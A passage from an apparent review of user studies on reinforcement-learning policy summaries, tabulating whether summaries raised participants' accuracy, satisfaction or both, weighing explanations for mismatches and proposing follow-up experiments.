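| Both rise | 2018 Pacman experiments: HIGHLIGHTS and "first" clips | Choose the better player | 40, saw both | Higher | Preferred, significantly only for the strong agent | Higher on two of three pairs |
| | 2018 Pacman experiments: HIGHLIGHTS and random clips | Choose the better player | 40 and 48, saw both | Higher | Preferred, significantly only for the strong agent | Mixed, then same |
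| | Huber and colleagues: HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips, with or without saliency maps | Describe strategies | About 33 per group, separate | Higher | Higher | Slightly higher without maps, untested |
| | *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*: explanations with and without uncertain conditions | Predict behavior | 21, saw both | Higher | Higher on all seven ratings | – |
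| Accuracy alone rises | 2018 Pacman experiments: HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and HIGHLIGHTS | Choose the better player | 48, saw both | Higher on one of three pairs | Same | Higher on two of three pairs |
| | Huber and colleagues: HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips, no maps | Choose the better player | About 33 per group, separate | Higher | Same | Same |
| | Septon and colleagues: bars and HIGHLIGHTS videos, driving and Pacman | Rank rewards | 127 and 159, separate groups | Higher | Same | Same |
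| | Septon and colleagues: HIGHLIGHTS and random videos, Pacman | Rank rewards | 159, separate groups | Higher | Same | Same |
| | Amitai and colleagues: two-outcome videos with bars, and either alone | Rank rewards | 115, separate groups | Higher | Same | Same |
| | Amitai and colleagues: the same comparison | Rank rewards | 49, saw all | Higher | 53% ranked the combination last | Same |
| | Amitai and Amir: DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS, Frogger | Choose the better player | 74, separate groups | Higher | Same | Same |
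| | Amitai and Amir: DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS, driving | Recognize goals | 45, saw both | Higher on one of two pairs | No clear preference | Same |
| | Solomon and colleagues: contrast boards and random boards | Choose the better policy | 149, separate groups | Higher | Same | – |
| | Lee and colleagues (2024): full lessons and clips alone | Predict paths | 68 per group, separate | Higher | Same | – |
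| | *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*: team plans and flowcharts | Answer questions about a team | 20, saw both | Higher | Higher on one of seven ratings | – |
| Preference alone rises | Admoni and colleagues: written summaries and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Match summary to agent | 192, rated both, tested on one | Same | 75.5% preferred text | Higher on one of three agents |
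| Neither rises | Huber and colleagues: clips with and without saliency maps | Both tests | About 33 per group, separate | Same, though one score fell by half | Same | Same |
| | Huber and colleagues: HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips, both with maps | Choose the better player | About 33 per group, separate | Same | Same | Same |
| | Septon and colleagues: HIGHLIGHTS and random videos, driving | Rank rewards | 127, separate groups | Same | Same | Same |
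| | Septon and colleagues: HIGHLIGHTS and random stills, both with bars | Rank rewards | 127 and 159, separate groups | Same | Same | Same |
| | Lee and colleagues (2022): clips chosen to surprise viewers and standard clips | Predict paths | 212 | Same overall | Same, but more effort | – |

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 21 rows, and ratings clearly rose with it in only four. The rows are not independent. Two studies account for four rows each, and Ofra Amir co-wrote the papers behind 17 rows, which share methods and many of their questions. The other four rows still include three of the four patterns, so the mismatch is not limited to one research group. Preference alone rose in few cases, perhaps partly because researchers designed nearly all of these methods to improve understanding.

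### Viewers cannot see what a summary leaves out

If people judge a summary only by what it contains, those who see one kind won't notice what it lacks compared with the other. Ratings should then be similar between groups that each see one kind, and should follow accuracy more closely when the same people see both. Among the 15 rows where accuracy rose, ratings also rose in one of the eight with separate groups and in three of the seven where everyone saw both kinds. This difference is in the expected direction, but one more study could reverse it.

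Two kinds of result don't fit this explanation. On the strategy test by Huber and colleagues, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more satisfied than people who saw random clips, even though nobody saw both. Viewers of the random clips apparently sensed that something was missing. In the flowchart study, people saw both summaries and knew their scores, yet rated the two about the same.

To test this explanation, researchers could have people rate random clips, watch HIGHLIGHTS clips of the same agent, and then rate the random clips again. A control group would watch a second set of random clips instead of the HIGHLIGHTS clips. If ratings fell mainly among people who had seen the HIGHLIGHTS clips, the lack of an alternative would probably explain their higher first ratings. Using the same video format throughout would rule out an effect of layout.

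### Text and familiar layouts feel clearer

Ease of reading is the most natural explanation for the one row where preference rose without accuracy, since Admoni and colleagues were comparing fluent prose with short video fragments. Familiarity may also have helped the flowcharts rate about as well as the more useful team plans. When Admoni and colleagues compared two explanations that were both in words, ratings and accuracy rose together. The combination of videos and bars, which about half of its viewers ranked last, was the most crowded of the three displays they saw.

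People can rate an unfamiliar layout lower and still use it as quickly as a familiar one. In the flowchart study, people took about as long to answer with the team plans as with the flowcharts, and they answered some questions faster with the team plans.

Layout can't explain the results in the rows where both summaries look alike. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips are both short videos of Pacman, and satisfaction on the choice test did not differ significantly between them. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, both groups watched a pair of policies side by side, and their satisfaction did not differ significantly either.

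To isolate the effect of good prose, a study could have people watch one agent play, then give some of them a well-written summary of that agent and others a well-written summary of a different agent. If both groups rated their summaries equally highly, they would be rating how well the summaries were written rather than how accurately they described the agent.

### One vivid clip outweighs the rest

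A striking clip can lower accuracy without lowering satisfaction, because a viewer who reaches a clear but wrong conclusion has no reason to be dissatisfied. This fits both rows for DISAGREEMENTS, where the hesitant frog and the car that always appeared in the bottom lane apparently misled viewers of HIGHLIGHTS.

Other rows may have the same problem. Like Huber and colleagues, Septon and colleagues made several sets of random summaries. But neither study describes more than one set of HIGHLIGHTS summaries, so everyone in a HIGHLIGHTS group probably saw the same few clips of each agent, and one memorable clip could have shifted the whole group's answers.

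This explanation doesn't account well for the benefit of the bars, which appeared in two environments with seven agents. It also doesn't explain why ratings did not rise among people who saw both a misleading summary and a better one.

Researchers could test the two explanations by recording each agent several times, making a HIGHLIGHTS summary from each recording and assigning the summaries to participants at random. If the advantage of DISAGREEMENTS in Frogger largely disappeared when the HIGHLIGHTS summaries lacked the hesitant hopping, that clip would explain the advantage. If the advantage remained, the contrast between agents would be the better explanation.

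### The rating and the test ask different questions

Satisfaction scales measure more than whether people can answer the test questions. A bar chart can help someone rank an agent's rewards but still seem to lack detail. Averaging all the satisfaction statements would hide that difference.

The 2018 comparison of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with HIGHLIGHTS is another good fit. Participants chose between two agents in the test but rated two videos of the same agent. Solomon and colleagues likewise asked whether the videos showed the effect of people's feedback. A video can show that well and still be a poor guide to the agent's overall skill.

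When users rate their confidence, however, they are rating their own test answers. Eight of the rows where only accuracy rose have confidence results, and confidence was flat in seven of them, so vague satisfaction questions can't be the whole explanation.

It would help if future studies asked people, after the test, how many questions they think they answered correctly. If these estimates rose with accuracy while satisfaction stayed flat, the estimates and the satisfaction ratings would be measuring different things. If the estimates also stayed flat, it would mean that people don't know how well they did.

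### Easy tests and small samples

The test of written summaries is the clearest case of one that may have missed a real difference, because participants could match summaries to videos by judging the agents' skill alone. Small samples also make differences in ratings harder to detect. By the earlier calculation for that study's identification test, an experiment with 33 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in satisfaction only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The comparison in which 192 people rated both text and video could detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

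Some of the flat ratings may therefore be real gains that the studies were too small to confirm. Of the seven rows with separate groups where accuracy alone rose, at least four had average satisfaction leaning the same way as accuracy:

- HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips on the choice test
- HIGHLIGHTS and random videos in Pacman
- DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS in Frogger
- contrast boards and random boards

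Sample size can't explain why people disliked the more accurate option. In the second study by Amitai and colleagues, 26 of 49 participants ranked the combination of videos and bars last, when about 16 would have if they had ranked the three explanations at random. Sample size is also unlikely to explain the Pacman ranking test, where the average satisfaction of people who saw bars and people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos differed by at most 0.05 points on a seven-point scale.

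Most existing studies adapted the same questionnaire, so researchers could pool their raw ratings without recruiting new participants. If the pooled ratings showed a clear difference, low statistical power would explain why the individual studies found only small differences. For the written summaries, a larger experiment with equally skilled agents would show whether the format users prefer is just as informative.

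No single explanation covers the whole table. Where separate groups watched similar videos, small samples and the lack of anything to compare are probably enough to explain why ratings and accuracy disagree. In four rows, people saw both summaries and did not clearly favor the more accurate one. In three of these, the summaries also differed in layout, which suggests that ease of viewing matters most when people can compare.

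### What group averages cannot show

Group averages can help a designer choose a summary, but they don't show whether a user should trust their own feeling of having understood the agent. That depends on whether, among people who saw the same summary, those who felt they understood the agent were the ones who answered correctly.

In this invented example, four people rate an old summary from 1 to 7 and take a ten-question test. Four others do the same with a new summary.

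| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old summary: rating | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Old summary: score | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| New summary: rating | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| New summary: score | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Both averages rise by 2 points, so this study would belong in the "both rise" part of the table. But within each group, the correlation between rating and score is zero. For example, the two people who rated the old summary 2 scored 3 and 5, and so did the two who rated it 4.

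The correlation across all eight people would be 0.5, entirely because of the difference between the groups. Researchers therefore need to calculate the correlation within each group. Conversely, two summaries could have identical average ratings even though, within each group, the people who felt surest were the most accurate.

None of the studies in the table seems to have published this correlation. Huber and colleagues came closest, recording whether people were more confident when they answered correctly, but they give no figures for the link. The "rank biserial correlations" in their paper measure how far apart two groups are. Amitai and Amir compared confidence only among people who had chosen correctly, but the correlation also requires data from those who chose wrongly.

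Lee and colleagues (2022) reported a correlation between confidence and map difficulty, but this doesn't show whether the more confident people were more accurate.

Group percentages can occasionally limit how well individuals could have judged their own performance. In Du and colleagues' study of robots in crowds, the percentages for random clips imply that at least half the participants found it easy to tell apart the two robots they ranked lowest, yet got the full order wrong. Their mistake may have involved the third robot, though.

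The researchers could probably calculate the missing correlations from data they already have. One group of 33 people would give only a rough estimate, because a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.58. Combining the four groups in the study by Huber and colleagues, after subtracting each group's averages, would narrow the interval to roughly 0.13 to 0.45.

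### The same gap elsewhere in explainable AI

Researchers found a similar mismatch in tests of AI systems that make single decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answer either by showing four plates it considered similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized.

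In one online experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers, and they preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar plates of food. In another, participants made the judgment themselves with the AI's advice. They preferred and trusted explanations that listed ingredients, but were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a person could spot the error by comparing the photograph with the AI's examples.

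Buçinca and colleagues also describe earlier evidence that opinions can mislead. Green and Chen found that people who were more confident in their performance tended to do worse, which is close to the correlation missing from the policy-summary studies. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they truthfully revealed its bias.

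Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily perform better with systems they prefer. Consistent with this, Admoni and colleagues found a strong preference without a detectable gain in accuracy in a 2026 policy-summary study. But in the second study in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ratings and accuracy rose together. The accuracy gains there were between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations, perhaps too large for participants to overlook.

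The 2020 experiments also raise doubts about the accuracy tests. Predicting an AI's answers forces people to study its explanations, which they may not do when making their own decisions. Most tests in the table have this weakness, because they ask participants to describe an agent, identify it or predict its behavior. Choosing a player to act for them is closer to a real decision, but participants still watch the summaries because that is the task.

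Asking people to explain their answers may add to the problem. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud led participants in a third, in-person study to put in extra mental effort. Many policy-summary studies ask for written reasons, which could have a similar effect, although Narayan detected none in a small experiment.

### Why preference is still worth measuring

A summary can help only people who look at it. Buçinca and colleagues warn about subjective measures, but they also write that preference and trust may predict whether people pay attention to an AI's explanations in realistic settings. They cite evidence that people treat thinking as labor and tend to choose the less demanding option, even in medical diagnosis.

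As a hypothetical example, suppose people choose the better agent 50% of the time without a summary. Summary A raises this to 80% among those who watch it, but only 30% do because it is tiring. Summary B raises it to 65%, and 90% watch it. Overall accuracy would be 59% with A and 63.5% with B, so B would help more even though it is less informative. A laboratory test that requires everyone to watch would favor A.

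Huber and colleagues noticed that some paid participants had stopped playing the videos after the strategy test. They removed 5 participants from the analysis of that test and 11 from the choice test because, judging by their records, they had not watched properly. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how much the videos help a viewer, but it also removes evidence of what happens when a summary fails to hold someone's attention.

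Researchers could separately measure whether people who like a summary use it more. They could give participants a decision to make, let them skip or close the summary, and record how long they watch. They would also need to check how carefully participants watch, because a pleasant summary might encourage people to keep watching without thinking about what they see.
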